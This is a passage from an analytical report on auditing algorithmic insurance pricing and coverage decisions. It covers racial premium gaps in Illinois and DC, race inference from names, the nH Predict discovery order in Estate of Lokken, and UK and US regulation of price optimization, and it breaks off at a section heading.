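The insurer passes only if the data give good reason to reject H₀. To check this, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably consistent with the data, and compares it with the tolerance, such as 5% in either direction.

| 90% interval for the gap | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | Gap detected | Pass |
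| −4% to 9% | No gap detected | Insufficient information |
| 7% to 10% | Gap detected | Fail |

The middle row shows the main advantage of Huang and Hooker's protocol. This insurer would pass an ordinary test, although the data are consistent with a gap of 9%. Under the protocol, the auditor collects more data or moves to a follow-up procedure agreed in advance.

Huang argues that insurers should carry the burden of proving their prices fair, UNSW BusinessThink reports. That seems reasonable for a company that controls the model and holds the data, but it can be hard on a small insurer. The number of quotes needed is approximately

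n = n₀ · σ² · (z₁ + z₂)² / (δ − true gap)²,

where σ is the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) in a pilot study of n₀ quotes. The two z's depend on how often the auditor is willing to make each kind of mistake. Suppose a pilot of 100 quotes has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the auditor wants a 5% chance of wrongly passing an insurer at the limit and an 80% chance of passing a fair one. An insurer with a true gap of 1% then needs about 620 quotes to prove its case against a 5% tolerance. With a true gap of 3%, which is still within the tolerance, it needs about 2,500.

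### Why the usual margin of error is wrong

Regression software normally treats the part of the outcome that a formula misses as random noise. That is reasonable for claims, since two identical drivers can have different luck. But a pricing model normally returns the same price every time an auditor requests the same quote. The auditor's formula misses that price because it is simpler than the insurer's, and the error is the same each time.

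These misses tend to follow a pattern. An insurer may add surcharges in certain territories that the auditor's formula leaves out, and minority neighborhoods may be concentrated in those territories. The usual formula for uncertainty,

σ̂² · (XᵀX)⁻¹,

uses one average size of miss, σ̂², for every quote. (Here X is the table of everything in the regression, including group membership.) If the misses are larger than average in minority neighborhoods, this will generally understate the uncertainty in the minority gap. If they are smaller, it will generally overstate it.

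The remedy is to keep each quote's own miss, rᵢ, next to its own characteristics, xᵢ:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ · (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) · (XᵀX)⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, after its shape. Huang and Hooker use a version called HC3, which gives extra weight to prediction errors on unusual quotes because the regression tends to fit those quotes too closely. Across the Illinois insurers, HC3 standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so no simple safety margin would have corrected the usual standard errors for every insurer.

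The coefficient-shift test has a further problem, because both regressions use the same prices. Someone who wants to know the weight of a coat can step on a scale with it and then without it. If the scale reads a kilogram too heavy both times, the difference is still right. Errors in two regressions on the same prices cancel in much the same way, as the formula for the variance (the squared standard error) of the shift reflects:

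Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2·Cov(φ, φ′).

Treating the regressions as independent drops the last term. This makes the shift look far more uncertain than it is, so the test rarely detects anything. In the Illinois data, including the term made the standard error 92% smaller on average. If the two coefficients are about equally uncertain, this implies that their correlation is above 0.99.

### What the audit found in Illinois

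The data come from a 2017 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and Consumer Reports. They had liability premiums from 34 insurance companies in each of 923 zip codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Illinois regulators supplied the average liability claims paid per insured car in each zip code from 2012 to 2014. People of color made up at least half the population in 104 of the zip codes.

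Premiums in those 104 areas averaged $482, compared with $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5%. Average claims were only 11.6% higher. Huang and Hooker then fitted the parity regression to each company separately:

ln P = μ₀ + β·Minority + γ·ln(Risk) + ψ·Chicago + r.

The comparison adjusts for risk, measured by the state's claims figure, and for whether a zip code is in Chicago. After these adjustments, premiums were still higher in minority areas at every company, from 9% higher at Garrison, part of the USAA group, to 43% higher at Metropolitan Property & Casualty. Huang and Hooker convert these percentages to between $34 and $158 a year by applying each one to the same average premium of $370. The dollar gap would therefore be different at a company that charges much more or less.

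All 34 companies failed the parity test, and the ordinary significance test also detected a gap at every one. To pass the parity test, a company had to keep the gap within $18.51 (5% of the average premium), a limit taken from a draft Colorado rule. It also had to keep the ratio of premiums between 0.80 and 1.25, a range based on the ratio used in US employment discrimination law. The paper's confidence intervals show which companies would have passed under each limit alone.

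| Tolerance | Pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the average premium | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |

Half the companies would have passed under the looser rule, including one charging minority areas about 20% more. (The paper's text says none of the intervals comes near the upper limit of the looser range, but its own table puts nine of them entirely above it.)

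For the proxy test, Huang and Hooker examined the coefficient on the state's risk measure. They divided each company's shift by its standard error and counted results above 1.645 as significant. The table shows four of the companies.

| Company | Shift | Result if regressions were independent | Corrected result | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers Automobile | 22.2% | 1.07 | 12.59 | Yes |
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 12.5% | 1.34 | 15.73 | Yes |
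| Geico Indemnity | 10.2% | 0.58 | 7.09 | Yes |
| Garrison | 7.8% | 0.32 | 4.00 | No |

All 34 shifts were significant under the corrected formula, but none was under the first. Sixteen were also above the 10% threshold, so Huang and Hooker flagged those companies. Two passages in the paper give 17, but the results section and the full table both support 16. With a 5% threshold, the same rule would have flagged all 34 companies, and with 15% only three.

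### Does the proxy result add anything?

The change from zero to 34 is good evidence that auditors should not treat the two regressions as independent. It says less about the insurers. By a standard result in regression, the shift equals the gap between the groups multiplied by how strongly W predicts group membership:

φ − φ′ = κ × (slope of A on W, holding X fixed).

All 34 companies had quotes for the same zip codes, so the second number is about 0.092 for each. Metropolitan's gap of 0.356 gives a shift of 0.033, and Garrison's gap of 0.087 gives 0.008. The proxy test here largely repeats the parity test on a different scale.

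The risk measure is also the state's average for all drivers and insurers. An insurer may never have used it, so a flag doesn't identify a variable that the insurer could remove from its model. Huang and Hooker chose it because it was the only rating variable in the public data, and they present the audit as an illustration of the method.

The corrected scores also need some caution. Converting every premium from dollars to cents would add the same constant to every logarithm, which would leave the shifts unchanged but change the standard errors produced by the formula as the paper prints it. The method also treats zip codes as independent, although neighboring ones often share a rating territory. The 34 companies belong to only 15 groups, and the two State Farm companies, for example, have identical gaps.

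### The industry's objection

Insurers disputed the ProPublica investigation as soon as it appeared. In Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute called ProPublica's comparison of premiums with claims "a fundamental actuarial mistake" because the premiums were for one careful driver, while the claims figures covered everyone in the zip code.

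This objection has some force. Two zip codes can have the same average claims even if a few reckless drivers cause most of the crashes in one, while badly designed junctions endanger every driver in the other. A careful schoolteacher is a worse risk in the second area, and an insurer could fairly charge her more there, but the audit would count the whole difference as unexplained. However, this would explain the Illinois results only if careful drivers in minority areas were a worse risk than their areas' average claims indicate, and by enough to account for the gap at many companies.

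ProPublica checked its risk measure against a 2015 California filing that disclosed the insurer Nationwide's own losses. According to Huang and Hooker, the correlation between Nationwide's losses and the statewide figures by zip code was 0.96. This supports using statewide data, but it comes from one insurer in another state, and it doesn't show how risky the schoolteacher would be in each place. The correlation could also be high even if the figures were consistently too low for one kind of neighborhood.

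ProPublica and Consumer Reports rebutted the column two days later in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017). PCI, another trade group, replied in *Insurance Premiums are Based on Risk of Loss* that insurers never collect or use race in rating. This reply, like the British insurers' similar one to Citizens Advice, doesn't rule out proxies. The Illinois insurers could have settled much of the dispute by releasing the schoolteacher's expected claims cost in each zip code.

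### Guessing race from a name and address

The Illinois audit used the racial makeup of neighborhoods, so it can't tell what individuals pay. Auditors who have customers' records but not their race often infer it with Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. The method combines census data on names and places:

P(race | names, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race).

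Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighborhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Based on surname and neighborhood alone, the probability that a resident with this surname is Black is (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group will label all such residents Black and be wrong about a third of them.

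*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) measured the effect of these mistakes using 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose records include self-reported race. Among voters the method labeled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% white. It also labeled 32% of Black voters white. The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code.

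| How the researchers assigned race | Black voters' extra premium per month |
|---|---|
| Self-reported | $2.66 |
| Inferred, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Inferred, using actual premiums | $3.42 |

Mixing shrinks the gap because each labeled group contains members of the other. If j is the label and k is a person's true group, the average for a label is

Σ (number of people from group k labeled j) × (effect of group k) / (total labeled j).

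An audit that infers race mislabels some white voters as Black, which lowers the average for the group labeled Black, and some Black voters as white, which raises the average for the group labeled white. Without other effects, these errors would make the audit understate the disparity.

The estimated gap was higher than the true one because the errors in inferred race depended on where people lived. A white voter in a mostly Black zip code is more likely to be mislabeled as Black, and premiums there may be high for everyone, so these errors can add high premiums to the group labeled Black. The estimate was still too high after Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, with a gap of $2.27 using inferred race and $1.74 using self-reported race. Location may matter less in an audit of real customers' prices, which also vary with driving record and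 credit.

An auditor can't assume that inferred race gives a cautious estimate of discrimination. Self-reported race for even a sample of customers would help show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on people's race and run the test without showing the data to insurers.

### How accepted risk factors decide the verdict

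Better standard errors and better data on race cannot determine which price differences are legitimate. *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* (Nibbelin, 2026) describes how Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, handles this question. The auditor measures the price gap between groups, and the regulator decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company proposes factors that might explain the gap, and the auditor measures it again after accounting for the factors the regulator accepts. This repeats until the regulator accepts the gap or the company has no more explanations to propose.

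Washington, DC's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) hired ORCAA for a study of this kind, and 23 insurers supplied data for 2019 to 2021 (DISB, 2024). *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* covers policies with one car and one driver, and uses BIFSG to infer race. The average premium was $1,031 for Black drivers and $705 for white drivers.

| Accepted factors | Black drivers' extra premium |
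|---|---|
| None | $325 |
| Four basic factors, including driver's age and driving record | $295 |
| Those and others, including marital status, coverage limits and lapses in cover | $271 |

DISB accepted a factor if an ordinary person could understand why it would affect losses, or if it had no strong link with race. It did not collect data on credit scores or homeownership discounts, which some DC insurers use, and said there was arguably no rational explanation for why such factors predict accidents. It also acknowledged that a company's rating plan can fully explain any premium, so accepting every rating factor would eliminate the racial gap in premiums.

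In the part of the study's data that could be matched, Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers but had 2.38 times the losses. Insurers paid out 60% of Black drivers' premiums in claims and 36% of white drivers'. If the share had been 36% for both groups, Black drivers' average premium would have been about $1,690 instead of $1,024. An auditor who accepted past losses as a risk factor could conclude that Black drivers were undercharged, while one who accepted only the factors in the table would find that they paid $271 too much.

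NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, said the study's method was flawed and that its results did not support a finding of unfair discrimination in any case. DISB had not made such a finding. It said it aimed only to measure the difference, and it set no limit on how large a difference would be acceptable. It also cautioned that higher losses don't show that Black drivers are less skilled, since wealthier people can pay for small repairs without making a claim and may live near better roads.

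DISB's *Unintentional Bias Claims Analysis* says the figure of 2.38 already accounts for driver and vehicle characteristics, but in the original report it is a simple ratio of average losses. The department has planned a second study to find out why losses differ. It will compare claims from 2022 to 2024 at the ten largest insurers with street lighting, potholes, speed cameras and other local conditions. If bad roads explain much of the difference, the regulator will still have to decide whether the people who drive on them should pay more.

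## How can an outsider tell what a system is optimizing?

An audit can show that one group pays more than another, and sometimes that accepted risk factors don't account for the difference. But different explanations of why the insurer charged those prices may fit the quotes equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem. If two explanations predict exactly the same prices, collecting more quotes won't distinguish them, so an outsider needs a different kind of data.

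### Two quotes and three explanations

Suppose an insurer quotes one customer $1,300 and another $1,050. Each price is the sum of expected claims, expenses and a margin, but the customers see only the total. At least three pricing methods could produce these quotes.

| Method | $1,300 customer | $1,050 customer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk pricing, with a margin of 25% of cost | Claims $940, expenses $100, margin $260 | Claims $740, expenses $100, margin $210 |
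| Expense-based pricing, with the same 25% | Claims $740, expenses $300, margin $260 | Claims $740, expenses $100, margin $210 |
| Price optimization | Claims $700, expenses $100, margin $500 | Claims $700, expenses $100, margin $250 |

Under risk pricing, the first customer pays more because he is likely to claim more. Under expense-based pricing, the two are equally risky, but he costs more to serve, perhaps because an agent earned a commission on his policy. Under price optimization, they cost the same in every way, and he pays more because he is less likely to leave. (These are the loyal customer and the shopper from the earlier Allstate discussion.)

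Claims data would show whether risk explains the difference between the two customers' premiums, and expense data would show whether the cost of service does. If the two customers have the same expected claims and service costs, the insurer still has to explain why its margin on the first is $250 larger. The reason might be innocent, such as a temporary cap on the second customer's premium increase.

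An auditor with retention data can run a more precise test. In the profit formula from the Allstate discussion, the best markup equals the probability of renewal divided by how much that probability falls with each extra dollar. At $1,300, the loyal customer's probability of renewing is 0.5 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.001, so the markup should be 0.5/0.001 = $500. For the shopper, it should be 0.5/0.002 = $250. Both figures match the margins in the table. Two matches could be a coincidence, but the same pattern across thousands of customers would be strong evidence that the system sets prices to maximize profit. The auditor could also check whether prices moved when the insurer updated its retention model but not its cost model.

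For this test the auditor needs the insurer's own retention estimates, because the insurer bases its prices on those even if they are wrong. The auditor also still needs cost data. Suppose each customer costs $1,000, but the insurer expects $200 of later profit from anyone who renews. It will act as though a renewal costs $800, and its best prices will again be $1,300 and $1,050. An outsider with only prices and retention data couldn't tell this insurer from one with costs of $800 per customer that cares only about this year's profit.

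### What four kinds of evidence can establish

Outsiders rarely get claims, expense and retention data together. They usually have to work with one or two of the following.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prices set against filed cost estimates | Something besides estimated cost affected prices | What that was, and whether the estimates are sound |
| Outcomes before and after a company adopts a tool | Decisions changed at about that time | Whether the tool, the staff or the rules changed them |
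| The training target | What the prediction measures | What the company does with the prediction |
| Internal records of goals and staff incentives | What managers wanted and rewarded | How many customers it affected |

Reporters could analyze Allstate's Maryland plan because the company had filed its cost-based premium for each policy next to the price it proposed to charge. But an insurer produces its own cost estimates. If it raised the estimated cost of insuring people with some trait that loyal customers share, the filed cost would match the price, and comparing the two would not reveal the markup.

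Health insurers file cost data too. In March 2026 the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict asked for the bids the company submits to Medicare. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), these contain the inputs and calculations behind each plan's premium. UnitedHealth at first declined to produce them. The plaintiffs want the bids to calculate how much members overpaid, but the bids might also show whether the company expected to pay for less nursing care once it adopted nH Predict. An expected drop would not be enough to show that the tool was the reason, since the company could also have expected healthier members.

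Comparisons over time have a different weakness, because companies often change several things at once. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth began managing some post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's plans on or around July 1, 2019, and that the plans did not use nH Predict before then. A change in outcomes after that date could therefore come from nH Predict or from naviHealth's staff or procedures.

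In a sworn statement filed with the memorandum, Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, said that until May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for skilled nursing to a physician. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these requests was about the same in June 2024 as in 2022, so it doesn't seem to have fallen after the reports stopped. This is modest evidence that the reports weren't driving refusals to admit patients. But it rests on a single month of later data, and physicians may have kept habits they formed when they had the reports.

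An outsider who knows a model's training target can tell what its predictions mean. The care-management algorithm, for example, was trained to predict cost. But the target doesn't show how an insurer uses a prediction, such as whether it uses a forecast of nursing home days to plan its budget or to stop paying for care.

Internal records can show which use the company intended, but a manager who wants approval for a purchase may exaggerate the savings, and the company may not enforce a staff target. An outsider would still need records of individual decisions to find out how many patients a target affected.

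### What the court ordered in *Lokken*

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken* sought internal records of this kind through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. Their surviving contract claims rest on UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

In an *Order* dated March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted many of their requests and refused others.

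| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its development goals and anticipated benefits, whether it was meant to supplant physicians' decisions, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents about using it to handle post-acute claims, and any projected savings on those claims | The overall value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
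| Staff | Performance measures, pay and discipline for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Reviews of nH Predict by the company's AI Review Board, and the names of its members | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

A party seeking evidence in discovery has to show that the evidence is relevant to a claim or defense and that the request is proportionate. Elkins wrote that UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict was "at the heart of Plaintiffs' claims", so the tool's purpose and developers were plainly relevant. She also found projected savings on post-acute claims directly relevant. UnitedHealth had already agreed to hand over much of the material on how the tool works.

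Some of the records go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealthcare's plans began using the tool. Elkins reasoned that changes in policies, incentives, discipline and denials after the plans adopted it could be circumstantial evidence that the company broke its contract. She cited the Senate finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after 2019.

That finding is weaker support than the order implies. It covers skilled nursing, but also inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. In the same order, Elkins accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that it doesn't use nH Predict for the latter two, and refused the plaintiffs' request for policies at those facilities. The finding also concerns admissions, whereas most of the plaintiffs' complaints are about coverage that ended after admission, typically within 8 to 19 days, according to the Estate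 of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). The older records are still relevant, because a fair comparison needs a baseline.

In one sentence, Elkins said she was not persuaded that the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines were relevant to the contract claims.

### UnitedHealth's objections

UnitedHealth Group argued that the case depended only on whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in denying coverage. It said that documents about how staff used the tool would answer that question, and that the plaintiffs had not tried to explain why they also needed the data, rules and code. The court ruled for the company on this point.

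The insurer had less success arguing that its reasons for buying naviHealth didn't matter because seeking profit is not bad faith under contract law. Elkins kept its general finances out of the case but ordered it to produce the projected savings on post-acute claims. This distinction is sensible because every insurer wants to make money, while a forecast of how much naviHealth would save on nursing home stays would reveal much more about what the company expected the purchase to change.

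UnitedHealth also argued that the AI Review Board's work was irrelevant because breaking an internal AI policy would not breach a contract with members. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken, the company first answered that the "Responsible AI Board" named in the plaintiffs' request did not exist, but later acknowledged an Artificial Intelligence Review Board.

UnitedHealth objected to producing staff records partly because of the time it would take. One of its directors estimated that collecting personnel files for naviHealth's 2,300 current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours. UnitedHealth also argued that care coordinators, who work with patients and facilities during a stay, can approve coverage but can't deny it, so their performance targets couldn't show what physicians relied on.

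### Why coordinators' targets matter even if only physicians deny care

The argument about coordinators fails even if UnitedHealth is right about its physicians. A coordinator who reviews a stay either approves more days or refers the case to a physician, so the coordinator decides which patients face a possible denial.

Suppose 1,000 patients still qualify for care, and physicians wrongly deny 10% of the qualifying patients they review. If coordinators refer 100 of these patients for review, 10 lose coverage. If a length-of-stay target leads coordinators to refer 400, 40 lose coverage. The physicians apply the same standards in both cases, and the number of wrongful denials can rise even if no physician sees an estimate from nH Predict.

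The estimate can also affect when a physician looks at the case. Druga said that staff use nH Predict to help set review dates, although the coordinator has the final say on the schedule. Notices ending coverage could therefore cluster around the predicted discharge date simply because that's when the reviews take place, which makes such clustering weaker evidence that the company treats estimates as limits.

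A better test would compare reviews of patients in similar condition. If physicians were much more likely to end coverage at a review on the predicted date than at one three days earlier, the estimate was probably influencing them. If the two rates were about the same, the clustering would come from the review schedule. Even then, patients reviewed early would have had more chances to lose coverage.

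A sample of patient records could be enough to show how closely decisions followed the estimates. UnitedHealth Group said it had offered records for a statistically valid random sample of the proposed class, and that the plaintiffs never responded. Elkins instead required the company to identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 members. Those people can testify about how they worked, but their names alone won't show how much the estimates were followed.

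### What remains undecided

The order decides what evidence UnitedHealth has to produce, but not whether the company broke its promise. Elkins wrote that the parties could argue later about whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action, and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial.

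Those dates may have moved. On September 1, Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its answer and told both sides to propose new deadlines, according to a minute entry from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). The company wanted to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over rates that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs replied that in an earlier case the doctrine had not protected a practice the insurer never disclosed to the regulator.

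Members and regulators outside the case may learn little from the documents. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, notes that discovery materials will not be public. Some may still become public in later motions or at trial.

### Would the source code reveal the objective?

Two insurers could run identical copies of a program that predicts a 17-day stay for a patient. One might use the prediction to decide when to order a hospital bed for the patient's home. The other might tell coordinators to keep patients' total days within 1% of the total predicted, as naviHealth's 2023 goals did. A programmer comparing the code would find no difference, because the second insurer set its objective in staff performance reviews. If the plaintiffs could get only the code or the staff records, the staff records would be more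 useful.

The best argument for access to the code is that developers can also build an objective into the prediction, and staff memos might never mention it. Suppose half of a group of similar patients stay 12 days and half stay 22. A model that predicts the average gives everyone 17 days. If the developers instead penalize each day of overestimation three times as heavily as a day of underestimation, a model that minimizes the total penalty gives everyone 12 days.

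| Prediction for everyone | Penalty for 12-day patients | Penalty for 22-day patients | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 17 days | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 22 days | 30 | 0 | 15 |

The software will output 12 days. A coordinator who follows the estimate in good faith could end half of the stays ten days early, even though the number is still labeled an "expected length of stay" in the manual. Nothing in the court filings suggests that nH Predict works like this, but the plaintiffs might not be able to rule it out from the documents they are due to receive unless a developer wrote the penalty down.

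Experts with the software could also change one detail about a patient, such as whether they live alone, and see whether the estimate changes. They could look for steps that shorten the estimate after the model produces it. They should be able to check this in the code, which determines what the program calculated, while a design document can be out of date or wrong. They would need the version that was running on the day of each decision.

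Even the full code would not include the training data, which may be the more serious gap. The code would look the same whether the patients in nH Predict's database stayed until they recovered or left when an insurer stopped paying. Druga's statement establishes that the data come only from skilled nursing stays, but not who decided when those stays ended.

Elkins's refusal is easier to defend in a contract case than it would be in an investigation of the tool. Whether an estimate is biased or accurate doesn't prove whether software or a physician made the decision. A regulator investigating whether nH Predict underestimates patients' needs would have a much stronger claim to both the data and the code. An independent expert could do much of that investigation without making either public, by running the tool on past cases and matching each estimate to the review date, the coordinator's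 recommendation and the physician's decision.

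## What do regulators forbid, test and require?

A regulator can demand records that the plaintiffs in *Lokken* have to seek in court. It can also ban the use of certain data, limit the resulting prices or decisions, prohibit certain purposes, or specify how an insurer must supervise its models. Few rules address purpose directly, so an insurer can often comply while still optimizing the same quantity.

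| Measure | What it acts on | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UK renewal-pricing ban | Prices | Binding since January 2022 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 21-169 | External data and its effects on protected groups | Binding statute and governance regulation; the testing rule is a 2023 draft |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) | Effects on protected groups | Guidance on existing law |
| State limits on automated medical denials | Who may refuse care | Binding in several states |
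| EU AI Act, life and health insurance | Documentation and oversight | Binding law, with a delay proposed for these duties |
| NAIC model bulletin | Company procedures | Guidance, adopted state by state |
| Connecticut proposal (December 2026) | Continuing tests | Proposal |

### Forbidding an input

A ban on an input is fairly easy to check, because an examiner can look for the variable in the model. The European Union, for example, bans insurers from using sex to set premiums. But a permitted variable can carry the same information, as location did in the earlier city and countryside example. An input ban also doesn't change the model's target. An insurer that charges more to people who are unlikely to leave could stop using credit scores and still estimate loyalty from years as a customer and past renewals.

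Colorado went further in 2021 with Senate Bill 21-169, which bars insurers from using external consumer data, or any algorithm that relies on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. External consumer data is information, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, that insurers add to traditional underwriting factors. Discrimination is unfair under the law if the data correlate with a protected characteristic, the result is disproportionately bad for people with that characteristic, and the harm exceeds what the data's link to losses and costs can justify.

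The law's provisions on algorithms therefore depend on both a model's inputs and its outcomes. They would not cover a retention model built entirely from the insurer's own records, although the law's general ban on unfair discrimination would still apply.

### Testing the outcome in Colorado and New York

Colorado's statute leaves the details to regulations for each type of insurance. Since November 2023, a binding regulation has required life insurers to govern and document their use of external data, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. A draft rule on how life insurers must test for discrimination came out in September 2023. Huang and Hooker still described it as a draft when they used its 5% tolerance in their 2026 audit.

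Under the draft, a life insurer would infer applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups, after accounting for factors such as age, tobacco use and policy size. If it found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums, it would run a second round of tests to find the variables responsible.

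An insurer could pass a test for racial gaps in premiums while overcharging half its customers. If half of its Black customers and half of its white customers rarely shop around, and the insurer adds $200 to each of their premiums, the average premium rises by $100 in both groups and the test finds no gap. The test would detect the markup only if the share of customers who rarely shop around differed by race.

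In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services said insurers should check whether an AI system or external data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group before using it in underwriting or pricing. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. Even with such a reason, the insurer should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs. The department suggests several statistical measures but sets no numerical threshold for passing.

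A circular letter only states how the department interprets existing law, but an insurer that ignores it risks being found to have broken that law. The search for alternatives is the most demanding step, and its result depends on how the insurer defines its needs. If it says it needs the most accurate possible forecast of claims, almost any alternative will fall short. Even an honest search may not find an alternative, as when the Federal Trade Commission tried to build a credit score with smaller racial differences and could not.

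### The UK ban on charging loyal customers more

Britain has run the largest experiment with a rule on prices. The FCA studied home and car insurance and found that firms commonly offered new customers a low price and raised it at each renewal, which is called price walking. Most firms used complex models to identify the customers least likely to switch. Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices* reported the regulator's interim estimate that price walking hurt about six million people, who together could save £1.2 billion a year by paying the average premium for their risk.

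Since January 1, 2022, an insurer may not offer a renewing customer a higher price than it would offer an equivalent new customer. The rule covers home and car insurance and extras sold with them. It doesn't define "equivalent", so the insurer in effect runs its own pricing model as if the customer were new and treats the result as the maximum renewal price.

A senior manager at each firm has had to attest every year that the firm complies. After the first round, the FCA found that many firms had described their approach clearly but that "key evidence was often omitted", as quoted in Intelligent Insurer's *UK insurers talk the talk on fair pricing* (2022). In June 2025 the FCA began consulting on scrapping the attestation return.

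The FCA predicted that the pricing rule would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years. Its first figure was £3.7 billion, which the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* page attributes to a coding error. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) examines the rule's effects using data on about a tenth of policies from 16 home insurers and 13 car insurers for 2019 to early 2024.

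| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Car, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Car, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

The home gap fell from £95.38 to £49.17, almost entirely because new customers paid more. That looks like a poor bargain until inflation comes into it. Insurers' expected claims on a home policy rose by about half over the same period, from £92 to £138, so an existing customer whose price stayed flat was getting a better deal. (The cost figures are rough, because several firms changed how they calculate them.)

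In car insurance, the gap between what new and existing customers pay widened from £20.76 to £109.19 after the ban. The FCA counts this as a success because existing customers are safer drivers on average and should pay less. Before the ban, the two groups paid nearly the same because markups on loyal customers offset their lower risk.

### Did the ban lower prices overall?

Average prices can't isolate the ban's effect, because repair costs surged just after it began. The ban also applied to every insurer, so Chan and colleagues had no unaffected insurers to use for comparison. They sorted policies into groups with the same insurer, seller, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how steeply the margin in each group had risen with every year a customer stayed. Then they compared price changes in groups with heavy price-walking to changes in groups with little or none.

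The ban cut car premiums by an estimated £6.63 per policy, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. Across 27.9 million policies, that is about £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast. The FCA had also forecast savings of £1.7 billion for home insurance, but there was no statistically significant effect on home premiums. Two suggested explanations are that the home market is less competitive and that the effect was too small for the method to detect.

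If the ban also led insurers that had never price-walked to change their prices, perhaps because rivals no longer offered cheap introductory deals, the comparison would not capture any change common to both groups.

That possibility is central to Coen, Gavazza and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Inaction*, an independent study of the car market. In their model, customers buy for two years. A share λ of them never look around at renewal, and without a ban an insurer charges those customers the highest price it can, K. All amounts are measured above cost. With two equally popular insurers, the price for new customers is

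p = c − δλK / (2 − λ).

Here c reflects how strongly customers prefer one insurer to another, and δ is the value the insurer places on a pound of profit next year. The second term is the introductory discount, which grows with the number of passive customers because the insurer is paying for the chance to overcharge them later.

Suppose c is £100, K is £200, half of customers are passive and δ is 0.9. The discount is 0.9 × 0.5 × £200 / 1.5 = £60, so new customers pay £40 above cost.

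| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| New customers and those who shop around | £40 | £113 |
| Passive customers at renewal | £200 | £113 |
| Average of all customers | £80 | £113 |

The ban helps passive customers at everyone else's expense, and in this example it raises the average price. It removes insurers' reason to offer discounts, so they compete less for new customers. Coen and colleagues prove that, in their model, average prices rise if insurers care enough about future profits and fall if the maximum renewal price is high enough.

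The £6.63 estimate suggests that the ban slightly reduced average car premiums. But it comes from the comparison with the blind spot, and the independent study can't confirm or refute it because its price data cover only quotes to people who were shopping. There is strong evidence that the ban narrowed the loyalty gap, but much weaker evidence that it made insurance cheaper.

### How an insurer can comply and still profit from loyalty

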